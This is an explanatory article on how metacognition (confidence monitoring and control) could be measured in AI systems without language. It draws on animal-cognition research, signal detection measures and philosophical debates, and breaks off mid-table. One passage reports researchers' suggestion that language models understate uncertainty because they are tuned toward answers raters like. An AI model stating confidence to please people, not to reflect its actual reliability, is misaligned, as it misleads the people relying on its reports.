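# Metacognition in AI systems other than language models

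## Metacognition without language: definitions and measures

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. For example, a reader may notice that they haven't understood a page and reread it. The psychologist John Flavell brought the word into wide use in the 1970s, for what people know about their own thinking and how they regulate it. Psychologists have mostly studied metacognition by asking people how sure they are of an answer or whether they will remember it tomorrow. A program that steers a car, a network that sorts photographs and an agent that plays a puzzle game cannot answer such questions, so it is harder to establish whether they monitor their own thinking. Researchers have to look for evidence in the systems' behaviour or internal signals.

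The question of how to measure metacognition without language comes up now partly because most recent studies of metacognition in AI use large language models, programs that learn to continue text. Researchers use these models because an experimenter can ask one how sure it is, but some AI systems operate with nobody there to ask. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) distinguishes between AI systems that decide alone, those that decide jointly with a person, and those that only advise. Joint and advisory systems have to estimate their uncertainty and communicate it. A system that decides alone, such as a car with no human supervisor, has to estimate its uncertainty and act on the estimate, but doesn't have to report it. Animal researchers developed ways to study uncertainty without verbal reports decades ago, because their subjects couldn't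 give any.

### Monitoring and control

The standard vocabulary comes from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which divides a cognitive system into two levels. The object-level remembers, perceives or decides, and what happens there is also called the first-order process. The meta-level holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which changes what the object-level does next. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Control can start an activity, keep it going or stop it, but it brings back no information by itself, so a system also needs monitoring.

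Nelson and Narens use the running example of a student preparing for an exam. She goes through a list of foreign words and judges whether she would recall each one on the day, which is monitoring. She then spends more time on the words she is unsure of and drops the ones she has mastered, which is control. Either process can fail. In an experiment Nelson and Narens describe, students were told to study each item until they were certain of getting it right, but they recalled 49% of the items on the test. They may have misjudged what they had learned, or judged it well enough and stopped anyway. It is impossible to tell which from the score alone, and the same difficulty arises with machines.

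Nelson and Narens described two limiting cases that are useful for thinking about machines. In the first, a mechanism monitors a process but cannot control it. In the second, two equals exchange information, like heads of department who tell each other about their departments, but neither is a meta-level for the other. On this account, one part of a program does not become a meta-level just by receiving signals from another. The relation must run one way, so that the meta-level has a model of the first-order process and the first-order process has no such model. Researchers disagree about how much more a system needs before it counts as metacognitive.

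Monitoring can also be retrospective, judging an answer already given, or prospective, predicting a future answer. Nelson and Narens noted that three kinds of prospective judgement correlate only weakly with one another: how easy something will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one knows something one cannot currently recall. Success at one kind of self-monitoring is therefore poor grounds for expecting success at the others.

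None of these definitions mentions speech, but researchers study monitoring in humans mainly through people's reports of what they notice. Nelson and Narens treated such reports as fallible, comparing introspection to a telescope that a researcher examines to learn where its image is accurate and where it is distorted. In their view, a system could use even a distorted reading of itself to change its own behaviour, and an experimenter can look for this in a machine that does not use language.

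### Networks, agents, policies and values

Most of these systems are neural networks or contain them. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number computed from the sum. Together, the layers turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as one score for "cat" and another for "dog". A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the outputs with the right answers over many examples and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. The numbers that the units pass on while processing a particular input are the network's activations, and any internal sign of confidence must be somewhere among them.

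A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards instead of from right answers. It acts in an environment such as a maze or a video game, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in its current situation, usually by giving each available action a probability. Its value estimate predicts how much reward is still to come. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute the policy, the value estimate or both.

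Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its own answer or choice is correct. Value estimates and action probabilities are different quantities, though they are easily mistaken for it. A chess program's very low value estimate in a lost position may be correct, because it describes the position on the board. A policy may give two corridors of a maze a probability of one half each because it hasn't learned the way out, or because both corridors lead there equally fast.

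### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence can be good in two independent ways. The first is calibration, the match between confidence and the actual rate of success. For example, 75% of the answers a system gives with 75% confidence should be right (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Computer scientists usually summarise calibration as expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps.

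The second is type-2 sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a system's correct responses from its errors. ("Type 1" refers to the task itself, "type 2" to judgements about one's performance on it.) Take a network that classifies 100 images and gets 70 right. It assigns high confidence to 60 of the 70 correct answers and to 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start from a table of this form:

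| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 60 (type-2 hits) | 10 (type-2 misses) | 70 |
| Wrong | 10 (type-2 false alarms) | 20 (type-2 correct rejections) | 30 |

The type-2 hit rate is 60/70, or 0.857, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is 10/30, or 0.333. Plot the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical, and the network becomes a single point. A system with a finer scale of confidence gives several points, one for each place where the experimenter could draw the line between "high" and "low", and the curve through them is the type-2 receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The area under that curve is the type-2 AUROC. With one point the curve is two straight lines, from the bottom left corner to the point and from there to the top right corner, and the area beneath them is

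(1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.857 − 0.333) / 2 = 0.76.

The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. In 1,200 of them the correct answer has high confidence and the wrong one low, and in 800 the two tie, so the probability is (1,200 + 400)/2,100, again about 0.76. An area of 0.5 means confidence separates correct from wrong answers no better than chance, and an area of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

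A second network might also get 70 images right but report a confidence of 0.7 on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but its type-2 AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so its confidence can't help pick out the images that a person should check. Servajean and Servajean describe the opposite case, a participant who reports 100% confidence on every correct answer and 99% on every wrong one, and so has perfect sensitivity but very poor calibration. For a system that has to decide when to stop, wait or hand over, sensitivity is more basic than calibration, because a designer can often fix bad calibration by rescaling the confidence values, but rescaling can't add a distinction that the confidence signal never contained.

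### Correcting for accuracy

A weakness of the AUROC is that it depends on how good the system is at the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a subject who guesses throughout a two-choice test. Half the answers are right, but only by luck, so introspection can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. As the first-order evidence improves, confidence can better separate right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC rises even if the system's use of that evidence stays the same.

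Signal detection theory, the usual mathematical model of two-choice tasks, can be used to calculate how much type-2 AUROC depends on task performance. In its simplest form, each stimulus produces a quantity of internal evidence with bell-shaped noise, and d′ is the distance between the averages for the two kinds of stimulus, in units of the noise. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 gets 69% of trials right, and one with a d′ of 2 gets 84%. If both base their confidence on all the evidence behind their choices, the model gives type-2 AUROCs of about 0.66 and 0.80. Someone who compared only those figures would conclude that the second observer has better metacognition, though each observer's confidence separates right from wrong choices as well as its evidence allows.

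Meta-d′ removes this effect. For any value of d′, the theory fixes the type-2 curve that an ideal observer would produce. The experimenter works backwards by finding the ideal curve that fits the observed confidence ratings, and the d′ for that curve is meta-d′. Because meta-d′ and the actual d′ are in the same units, the ratio meta-d′/d′ measures efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence available to the decision. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence is lost between the decision and the confidence rating.

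The correction changes how to interpret the network's AUROC of 0.76 in the worked example. If the 100 images came from a two-choice task of even difficulty, an ideal observer with 70% accuracy would reach only about 0.67. A score above the ideal is possible because, as Servajean and Servajean point out, extra information can arrive between the choice and the confidence judgement. A more mundane explanation is that the images were not equally hard. A signal that tracked the blur or clutter in a picture would then score well without carrying any information about the network's own processing. Fleming and Lau assume roughly constant difficulty for this reason, but few machine-learning test sets meet that condition.

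Meta-d′ has other limits. Recent work has challenged the belief that the ratio is wholly independent of accuracy, as Servajean and Servajean acknowledge, and the method needs a task with two alternatives. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, first applied it to open-ended trivia questions but withdrew the analysis because, without a two-way choice, the ratio comes out near 1 whatever the system does. He instead measured the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, which is defined for any number of alternatives. An agent with a dozen possible moves would need a measure like this. Scoring errors can also distort the results. Earlier versions of the paper reported that language models' accuracy and the informativeness of their confidence were ranked in exactly opposite order, but this pattern disappeared once Cacioli corrected an automatic scorer that had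 marked correct answers wrong for being wordy.

### Language models as the comparison

Studies from 2026 find that language models carry usable information about their own errors, though less than they could, and that their verbal reports are often the least reliable measure of it. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks, such as guessing whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and found efficiency ratios between 0.5 and 1 in every case. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten small models to state their chance of answering a question correctly, and these estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with actual accuracy. After training, a readout from the models' activations reached 0.73, but on subjects far from the training questions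 it tracked how consistently a model would give the same answer, whether right or wrong. To test control, Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer. Eight withdrew their errors clearly more often than their correct answers, while five kept nearly everything, but these groupings are provisional because each model was run only once. The best evidence that confidence affects behavior comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). They added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it answered questions it was free to decline. It declined 7.0% of questions under the strongest "high confidence" pattern and 66.5% under the strongest "low confidence" pattern. This method doesn't require the model to report its confidence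 in words, so in principle it would also work on a network without language.

Verbal reports of confidence are ambiguous even when they are accurate. A language model learns from text in which people say how sure they are, and of what. When it produces "I'm not certain", the phrase may depend on an internal sign that this particular answer is unreliable, or it may be what people tend to write after that kind of question. A correlation with accuracy does not decide between the two, since questions that make people hedge are often hard for models as well. Later training adds to the ambiguity. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models express little uncertainty because developers tune them towards answers that human raters like, and raters dislike hedging. Stated confidence can still be related to a model's behaviour, but showing this takes more than asking the model. In experiments by Kumaran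 and colleagues, a model's stated confidence helped predict which questions it would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities it gave to its answers.

A network that has never processed a sentence about doubt cannot be imitating phrases that express it, so experimenters can rule out that explanation of its behaviour, but they need another sign of its confidence. Steyvers and Peters mention one from rats, which wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in the choice that should earn it.

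## What a system would have to show

A rat that waits longer for food after a correct choice than after a wrong one must have some internal signal that distinguishes the two. Researchers disagree about whether such a signal makes a rat, or a machine, metacognitive. Some require only that the signal guide behaviour. Others also require that it come from the system's own processing, that it represent a mental state, or that it be part of the system's model of its own mind.

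### Confidence that guides behaviour

Engineers and neuroscientists often work with a functional account of metacognition. On this account, a system only has to estimate how likely its decision is to be correct and use the estimate in choosing what to do next. O'Neill, Lagnado and Fleming (2025), in *Metacognition as modal cognition*, note that existing computational theories define metacognition through probabilities of this sort. They illustrate the idea with a simple detector. Let S be 1 when a stimulus is present and −1 when it is absent. The detector receives X = S + ε, where ε is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It answers "present" if X is above 0 and "absent" otherwise. If the two cases are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the answer is correct:

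1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|))

The detector outputs "absent" with a 99% chance of being right when X is −2.5, but only a 55% chance when X is −0.1. Suppose an engineer programs it to take a second reading whenever this chance falls below 80%, which happens when X is within about 0.7 of zero. The detector then satisfies the functional account, as does a medical classifier that refers doubtful scans to a doctor.

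Some researchers want more evidence of metacognition than this formula provides, because the probability that the answer "absent" is correct equals the probability that the stimulus is absent. The 99% can be read as a fact about the detector (its answer is probably right) or about the world (there is probably nothing there), and the detector behaves the same either way.

### Procedural metacognition

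The philosopher Joëlle Proust holds that animals and small children monitor their own cognition without a concept of a mind. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, calls this procedural metacognition and contrasts it with conceptual metacognition, in which a person applies concepts such as belief and knowledge to herself. One experiment she cites tested both kinds in three-and-a-half-year-olds who had learned which object went with which animal. Their explicit confidence ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten. But they looked longer at the smileys that stood for high confidence when they had remembered a pair.

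In Proust's account, metacognition relies mainly on information about how the brain processes a question, and little on the question's content. Useful cues include how many alternatives the question activates, how soon an answer begins to form and how long the whole process takes. The brain learns which cues have predicted success. When confidence differs from what earlier outcomes would support, the brain uses the mismatch as an internal error signal to correct later confidence. The cues produce feelings, such as knowing or uncertainty, which the agent uses to decide whether to answer, search further or give up.

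A machine with procedural metacognition would need a signal that depends on the course of its own processing, such as the time its activations take to settle, and would have to learn how well that signal predicts success. It would not need to represent itself as having beliefs. Proust adds that metacognitive feelings are conscious, a condition that is much harder to apply to a machine.

### Implicit and explicit systems

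Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, also distinguish two forms, but they define metacognition by the representations it uses. Their example is a group of neurons in the visual cortex whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The variance of the firing rates shows how far the neurons "agree", and so carries information about how reliable the estimate is. This information becomes a metacognitive representation, rather than just a correlation, when the brain uses it for control, for instance by giving a less reliable estimate less influence. Shea and colleagues call this system 1 metacognition, which is automatic, need not be conscious, and could arise through simple reinforcement learning.

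System 2 metacognition is explicit, and they suggest it is probably unique to humans. It lets a person say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful", and they propose that its function is to coordinate people. Learning processes can use any signal in their own brain but none in another person's, so partners in a task have to select which signals to communicate. Pairs of people who judge a faint stimulus together do better when they tell each other how confident they are. People also use the explicit system to work out what to do about low confidence, and they can change those strategies through discussion and teaching.

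A robot that combines a camera and a touch sensor, and gives the camera less weight when its readings are noisy, would have system 1 metacognition. Two robots that exchanged confidence values and worked out how to weight them would have at least part of system 2. But engineers can also connect one network directly to another's activations, so machines may coordinate well without an explicit system like the one humans have. On this hypothesis, humans needed that system because brains can't be connected in this way.

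### The first-order objection

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued since the 2000s that most of the evidence for metacognition in animals shows something simpler. He thinks the field confuses processes that control other processes with processes that represent them. *Two Concepts of Metacognition* calls the first kind executive and the second metarepresentational. Attention controls perception, for example, but nobody calls attention metacognitive. *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) makes the same point about monitoring. The brain continually checks unattended perceptions for anything relevant, but it checks what they represent in the world and doesn't have to represent them as perceptions.

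They apply this to the opt-out test, in which the subject may decline a trial for a safe outcome. Suppose a monkey has to choose the longer of two lines, and a correct choice is worth 1 to it, a wrong one −1 and declining 0.2. If p is the probability that the left line is longer, choosing left has an expected value of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which beats declining only when p is above 0.6. The monkey therefore declines when the lines are nearly equal, and the calculation involves only lines and rewards. Carruthers and Williams think the monkey does this by imagining each action and reacting to the likely result. Its belief that the left line is longer is weak, so choosing left looks unattractive. The weakness of the belief affects the choice directly, so the monkey doesn't also have to think that its belief is weak.

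Carruthers has suggested that some animals have a gatekeeping mechanism. When two plans are almost equally strong, it stops the animal from acting on the slightly stronger one and starts a search for information. The mechanism compares the strengths of the plans without representing the animal as undecided. Defenders of animal metacognition reply that assessing the outputs of first-order cognition is what they mean by monitoring.

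In memory experiments, monkeys decline more tests after longer delays. Carruthers proposes that they follow a rule such as "take the test only if X was on the screen", with a memory image supplying X. If the image has faded, the rule gives them no reason to take the test. On this account, the monkey's choice depends on whether it has the memory, and it doesn't have to monitor its memory.

Two findings support this view. Capuchin monkeys at first seemed unable to use the option to decline, and Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie suggested that they were simply less sensitive to risk than macaques. When experimenters raised the number of choices from two to six, which cut the success rate of guessing from 50% to below 20%, capuchins began to decline difficult trials. Carruthers had also predicted that people with autism, who often find it hard to represent mental states, would decline uncertain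 trials normally but judge their own uncertainty poorly, and Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues found this pattern. In both autistic and non-autistic adults, performance on the opt-out task barely correlated with the accuracy of confidence judgements. Carruthers and Williams accept that this is not conclusive, since people may have two separate forms of metacognition, as Proust believes.

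According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, the psychologist Josef Perner distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. He also suggests that a subject may decline a trial because it judges the trial to be difficult. That judgement depends on the subject's abilities, but this doesn't make it metacognitive, just as the remark "this room is hot" isn't metacognitive merely because it depends on the speaker's body.

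### Proust's reply

Proust agrees with Carruthers that feelings of uncertainty don't represent mental states as such. But she denies that this makes them first-order, because on her definition monitoring and control are enough for metacognition, and an agent can do both without metarepresentation. She thinks Carruthers builds a theory into his definition of "metacognition".

She also cites evidence that confidence is separate from expected reward. In experiments by Adam Kepecs and colleagues, rats identified the main component of a mixture of odours and then waited several seconds for a reward. They could give up and start a new trial, so the time they were willing to wait measured their confidence. Rats sometimes chose correctly and sometimes wrongly on the same mixture, with different levels of confidence. The activity of about 20% of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind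 the forehead, predicted whether the choice was correct and followed accuracy more closely than expected reward.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the rats had merely learned how often each odour was rewarded, but weaker evidence against Carruthers. In the detector described above, the same stimulus also produces different values of X on different trials, because the noise varies. When X is far from zero, the answer is more often right and the detector's degree of belief is higher. A rat's patience could therefore follow its accuracy because a stronger belief about the odour makes food seem more likely. Proust's cues from processing would be stronger evidence against Carruthers, because the time an answer takes to form is a property of the process that produced it, whereas X is evidence about the stimulus. Shea, in separate work on inference, calls procedural metacognition more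 than first-order for a similar reason, which is that the feeling concerns the process it regulates.

Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, is not convinced that this answers Perner. He examines Proust's model of two accumulators, mechanisms that add up evidence over time. One gathers evidence for each option until the evidence reaches a threshold, and the other adjusts the threshold in light of past successes and failures. It is natural to say that the second accumulator monitors confidence, but one could equally say that it measures how difficult a question can be before answering is no longer worthwhile. His own solution is to accept that such judgements are about the task and treat them as an ingredient of self-knowledge. A creature with the concept of uncertainty could follow the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you don't know the answer".

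Carruthers also objects that Proust's definition makes metacognition trivial. If predicting and correcting one's own processing is enough, the systems that control movement and combine the senses must be metacognitive too. Proust answers that metacognition serves informational goals, such as remembering or finding out, and that it produces conscious feelings which an agent can use or ignore. The first condition can be applied to machines, and it excludes a robot arm's controller, whose goal is to move the arm. A robot that weights its camera and touch sensor by their reliability has an informational goal, so only the second condition excludes it. Proust treats the automatic weighting of the senses as too low-level to count, while Shea and colleagues use it as an example of system 1 metacognition. Whether that robot has metacognition therefore depends on the definition, even if every detail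 of how it works is known.

### Model-free and model-based metacognition

In 2022 Carruthers and Williams narrowed their objection by distinguishing two kinds of metacognition. Model-based metacognition uses at least a simplified model of the thinker's own mind, and they hold that all work on human metacognitive judgements has studied this kind. Model-free metacognition represents one's own mental states or processes without such a model. They rejected two claims that animals have the model-free kind and defended two others.

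Carruthers and Williams argued that curiosity, interest and the signals that accompany a failed search of memory involve a representation whose content is *unknown*. This goes beyond their 2019 position, in which curiosity was an attitude towards a question about the world, such as where the food is, and animals responded to their ignorance without representing it. Their other claim was about mental effort. Many animals can decide how much attention to give a task, and on this view such decisions depend on a signal whose size represents how heavily the animal is using its executive resources.

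For a machine, the first claim would require a state that marks something as unknown and leads the machine to find out about it. An agent that earns a bonus for visiting places it predicts badly is sensitive to its ignorance, but it may have no such state. The second claim would require the machine to measure how much of a limited resource its thinking is using and weigh that against the value of continuing. This seems easy to build. A program that postpones jobs when the processor is busy comes close, unless the resource has to play the role that attention and working memory play in an animal. Model-based metacognition requires much more, because the machine would need a model of its own processes that it could use to predict or explain what it does.

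### Five tests

The five tests below combine demands that these accounts make separately with criteria that the psychologist Robert Hampton proposed for animal experiments and Proust adopts. Hampton requires a task that the experimenter can score and on which performance varies, and a second behaviour that regulates how the subject performs the task and improves the results. He excludes cases in which the subject relies on the relative attractiveness of the options on display, on cues in its surroundings or on its own visible hesitation.

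A system passes the *tracking test* if some signal in it separates its correct responses from its errors. An experimenter could run an image classifier on thousands of pictures of similar difficulty, record a candidate signal such as the highest output score, and calculate its type-2 AUROC. If no candidate is obvious, she could train a small readout to predict errors from the classifier's activations. A successful readout would show that the activations contain information about errors, but not that the classifier uses it.

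A system passes the *internal-source test* if its signal carries information about its own processing beyond what the stimulus and the reward history supply. Many trained networks are deterministic, so the same picture always produces the same activations. An experimenter can introduce variation by adding a little random noise to a middle layer, then show one picture hundreds of times. Because the picture and the reward history stay constant, any signal that still separates right answers from wrong ones must depend on events inside the network. The experimenter can also train a second network to the same accuracy from a different random starting point, so that it makes different mistakes. If the first network's signal predicts both networks' errors equally well, it is probably measuring how hard the pictures are. A degree of belief can pass this test, so a pass doesn't refute Carruthers.

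To pass the *control test*, a system must change its next step in the appropriate direction when an experimenter changes the signal. A correlation is not enough, since a blurred picture could lower the signal and independently make the network decline. O'Neill and colleagues draw on computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value, which cuts it off from its usual causes. An experimenter can set the signal in a network by changing the activations that carry it, as Kumaran and colleagues did with a language model. She can then rerun the same trial from the same earlier state with only that difference. Animal researchers can rarely come close to this, because they record from a small share of an animal's neurons and cannot repeat a trial exactly.

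A researcher who alters a network to make it more cautious would need to compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size, and check whether the network's answer and the evidence for it stay the same. If every change that makes the network more cautious also weakens that evidence, a degree of belief is enough to explain the caution. If she can change the caution alone, the network has a separate signal, which Carruthers's explanation of opting out doesn't require. That signal might still represent risk or difficulty, so she should repeat the experiment with different rewards and on different tasks.

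In the *transfer test*, the signal must still work on new tasks for which its use was never rewarded. Nate Kornell and colleagues used this method with monkeys to rule out that the animals had simply learned to decline particular stimuli. An experimenter could train a network to sort both pictures and sounds, but offer the option to decline only with pictures. She would then freeze the weights and offer the option with sounds. The network would pass if, from the first trials, it tended to decline the sounds it was likely to sort wrongly. Changing the signal's activations during the sound task would show whether the network was using the same signal as before. These results would still not rule out Perner's alternative, because a general sense of difficulty would also transfer.

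Shea and colleagues propose a harder test for explicit, or "system 2", metacognition. After training a subject to bet on its confident decisions, the experimenter reverses the rewards, so that bets are rewarded after decisions that are probably wrong. An animal with system 2 metacognition should be able to learn the new rule. A network could also learn it with enough retraining, so the number of trials it needs would be the informative measure.

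A system passes the *self-model test* if it represents the monitored state as its own. The experimenter has to separate "this is hard" from "this is hard for me", and the best way is to change the system but not the task. For example, an agent might be able to answer each question itself or send it to a second network, having seen how well both perform. The experimenter adds noise to one of the agent's middle layers. After a few errors, an agent with a self-model should send more questions to the second network, including other types of question that depend on the damaged layer. It shouldn't lower its estimate of the second network's reliability. The experimenter could then look for the activations that represent the agent's own reliability and set them low in an undamaged copy, which should produce the same behaviour.

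O'Neill and colleagues suggest another approach by describing metacognition as putting questions to an approximate model of oneself. When a stimulus is present, their detector reports it 84% of the time. But suppose the detector's reading, X, was −2.5 on a trial with no stimulus, which means the noise was −1.5. With the same noise and a stimulus present, X would have been −0.5 and the detector would still have answered "absent". A system has to represent its own noise to work this out. An experimenter could test for this without using words by letting an agent bet on such cases. Langland-Hassan pointed out that no non-verbal experiment had specifically tested whether animals apply mental concepts to themselves, so a good version for machines would be new.

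The accounts require different combinations of tests:

| Account | What a system would have to pass |
| --- | --- |
| Functional | Tracking and control |
| Procedural (Proust) | Tracking, internal-source and control, with transfer as supporting evidence; the signal must also be a conscious feeling |
| Model-free (Carruthers and Williams) | Internal-source and control, for a signal that represents ignorance or effort |
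| Model-based (Carruthers and Williams) | Self-model, even if the system judges itself inaccurately |
| System 1 (Shea and colleagues) | Tracking, internal-source and control |
| System 2 (Shea and colleagues) | The system 1 tests and transfer, including the reversed version; the system must also be able to communicate the signal |

### Metacognition and consciousness

Metacognitive monitoring is central to some theories of consciousness, so a system that passed these tests might seem to be conscious. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that they concluded no AI system of the time was conscious but found no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfied the indicators. One indicator, HOT-3, comes from higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious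 when the mind represents itself as being in that state. As worded in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), HOT-3 requires an agent with a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and a strong disposition to update its beliefs in line with metacognitive monitoring. A classifier that declines to label difficult pictures meets at most a small part of this requirement.

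Even a complete match would be evidence only for someone who accepts the theory behind the indicator. As *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) explains, the 2023 work also adopts the working hypothesis that consciousness depends on performing the right computations, whatever the system is made of. Butlin, Long and colleagues argued in a 2025 journal article that their method can accommodate other theories, but meeting an indicator can't show which theory is true. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports supportive evidence for HOT-3 in language models and explicitly makes no judgement about whether they are conscious. Human evidence is another reason for caution. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, opposes the view that metacognition and consciousness can occur separately, but Shea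 and colleagues cite experiments in which people slowed down after errors they did not know they had made.

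## The opt-out test, from dolphins to deep reinforcement learning

Animal researchers most often look for metacognition with the opt-out test. J. David Smith and colleagues first used it in 1995 with a bottlenose dolphin named Natua, and thirty years later another group gave a version of it to deep reinforcement-learning agents. Using the test on these agents creates a difficulty, because psychologists who doubt that animals are metacognitive often explain the animals' behaviour in it as reinforcement learning, which is how these agents learn.

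### A dolphin at its threshold

Natua heard one tone on each trial. Half the time it was 2,100 Hz, and the correct response was "high". Otherwise it was between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz, and the correct response was "low". A third response let him skip the trial, which earned no reward but made the next trial an easy one. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, report that Natua began to confuse low tones with the high one at about 2,080 Hz. He skipped most often near 2,085 Hz and rarely skipped tones that he could classify easily.

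Natua also hesitated on some trials, swimming slowly, waggling his head or working his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch rated these behaviours, and their ratings rose and fell with pitch as his skipping did. This hesitation looks like a sign of doubt, but sceptics can explain the skipping differently, because an animal could learn to skip whenever it notices itself hesitating.

### The explanation from rewards

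Sceptics pointed out that Natua made errors on tones near the threshold and lost rewards as a result. He could therefore have learned to avoid answering those tones without monitoring anything. Psychologists call this an associative explanation, because it assumes only that the animal links situations and responses to their consequences.

Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, built a model of this kind. Their data came from a macaque named Murph, who saw boxes of white dots at 60 levels of density and classified each as sparse (levels 1 to 30) or dense (31 to 60). A correct answer earned food, a wrong one earned a timeout, and skipping brought up the next trial. In the model, each box creates an impression that differs a little from its true level, so level 10 might look like anything from 8 to 12. The tendency to answer is strong for impressions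 at the ends of the scale and weak in the middle, where errors are common. The tendency to skip is the same for every impression, and the model makes whichever response has the strongest tendency. The model had only two adjustable numbers, but it matched the proportions of Murph's three responses across all 60 levels with an average error below 0.02.

In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) tried to rule out such explanations by breaking the link between a response and its reward. Monkeys and humans did a series of qualitatively different tasks and received feedback only after each block of trials, in a rearranged order, so they couldn't tell which answer had earned which result. Both species still declined the most difficult trials. Couchman and colleagues concluded that the monkeys might be monitoring their own decisions, though not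 necessarily with full self-awareness.

Le Pelley (2012) replied in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* with a simple reinforcement-learning model. The model reproduced the key findings of this experiment and several others that researchers had thought associative models could not explain.

A calculation separate from Le Pelley's model shows why delayed feedback doesn't prevent this kind of learning. Suppose a learner completes blocks of four trials and credits every response in a block with the block's total score. Answering one difficult stimulus loses half a point on average, and declining it loses nothing. The other three trials contribute the same amount on average whichever response the learner gives to that stimulus. The average block total is therefore half a point lower when the learner answers the difficult stimulus than when it declines. The other trials slow the learning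 without changing its direction, and rearranging the feedback doesn't change the total. Many reinforcement-learning agents learn from even less feedback, such as a single reward at the end of a long game.

### Replies to the reward explanation

One reply is that a model's good fit doesn't show how the animal made its decisions. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church fitted a second model to Murph's data. It assumes that he monitors his uncertainty, sets two confidence limits on the density scale, and skips whenever his impression falls between them, at 27.1 and 34.2. Both models have two adjustable numbers, and the average error was 0.014 for this one and 0.019 for the associative model. They then fitted each model to the other's predictions and found them mathematically equivalent. A person who consciously felt unsure could produce the same curve. Smith and colleagues concluded that the question can't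 be settled with these models, and they did not claim to have ruled out associative learning.

They also argue that a single system for monitoring uncertainty is a simpler explanation than a new associative cue for every experiment. Monkeys and humans share an evolutionary history and produce nearly identical results in some of these tasks, so it is reasonable to suppose that they use similar processes. That argument does not apply to an artificial agent, which shares no ancestor with humans and may produce the same behaviour through a different process.

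Smith and colleagues return to Natua's experiment to make a more ambitious argument. At the threshold, the tendencies to answer "high" and "low" are equally strong, so neither can control what the animal does, and there is no distinct "threshold tone" that it could learn to associate with skipping. They predict that nobody will ever condition a reflex such as salivation to a feeling of uncertainty at threshold. Whether or not this argument holds for dolphins, it fails for neural networks. Balanced evidence in a network is a pattern of activations like any other, and training can link it to the action "decline". A learner that kept a separate value for each range of its internal readings would learn from reward alone to decline in the middle range.

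Animal researchers have become more confident since Le Pelley's paper that some animals are metacognitive, though they don't all agree. Hampton concluded in 2009 that associative learning or other mechanisms that don't involve introspection could explain many of the demonstrations. In 2019, Smith, Jackson and Church wrote that the associative debate had "largely evaporated", while Beran still saw important empirical and theoretical challenges to accepting that some animals are metacognitive. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports a consensus that low-level associative learning can't fully explain how primates behave in these tests. That consensus rests on many experiments with different controls, and no artificial agent has a comparable record.

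### When the subject is a reinforcement learner

An engineer chooses a deep reinforcement-learning agent's learning rule and rewards, so we know that the agent learned to decline difficult trials through reinforcement. In monkeys, that explanation is only a hypothesis. If a curve like Natua's isn't enough to establish metacognition in a monkey, because reinforcement learning could have produced it, then the same curve isn't enough to establish metacognition in the agent.

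Such an agent may still be metacognitive. The learning rule only determines how the weights change, so training on rewards could produce a network that has learned which stimuli to avoid, or one that estimates on each trial how reliable its own evidence is. The experimenter has to test which of these the agent has learned to do.

Suppose a correct answer pays 1 point, an error costs 2 and declining pays 0. If p is the probability of being correct, answering pays p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, on average. This is above zero when p exceeds 2/3. Now take a single stimulus, A, that sometimes produces a clear internal reading and sometimes a noisy one, equally often:

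| Internal reading of A | Correct answers | Average payoff for answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
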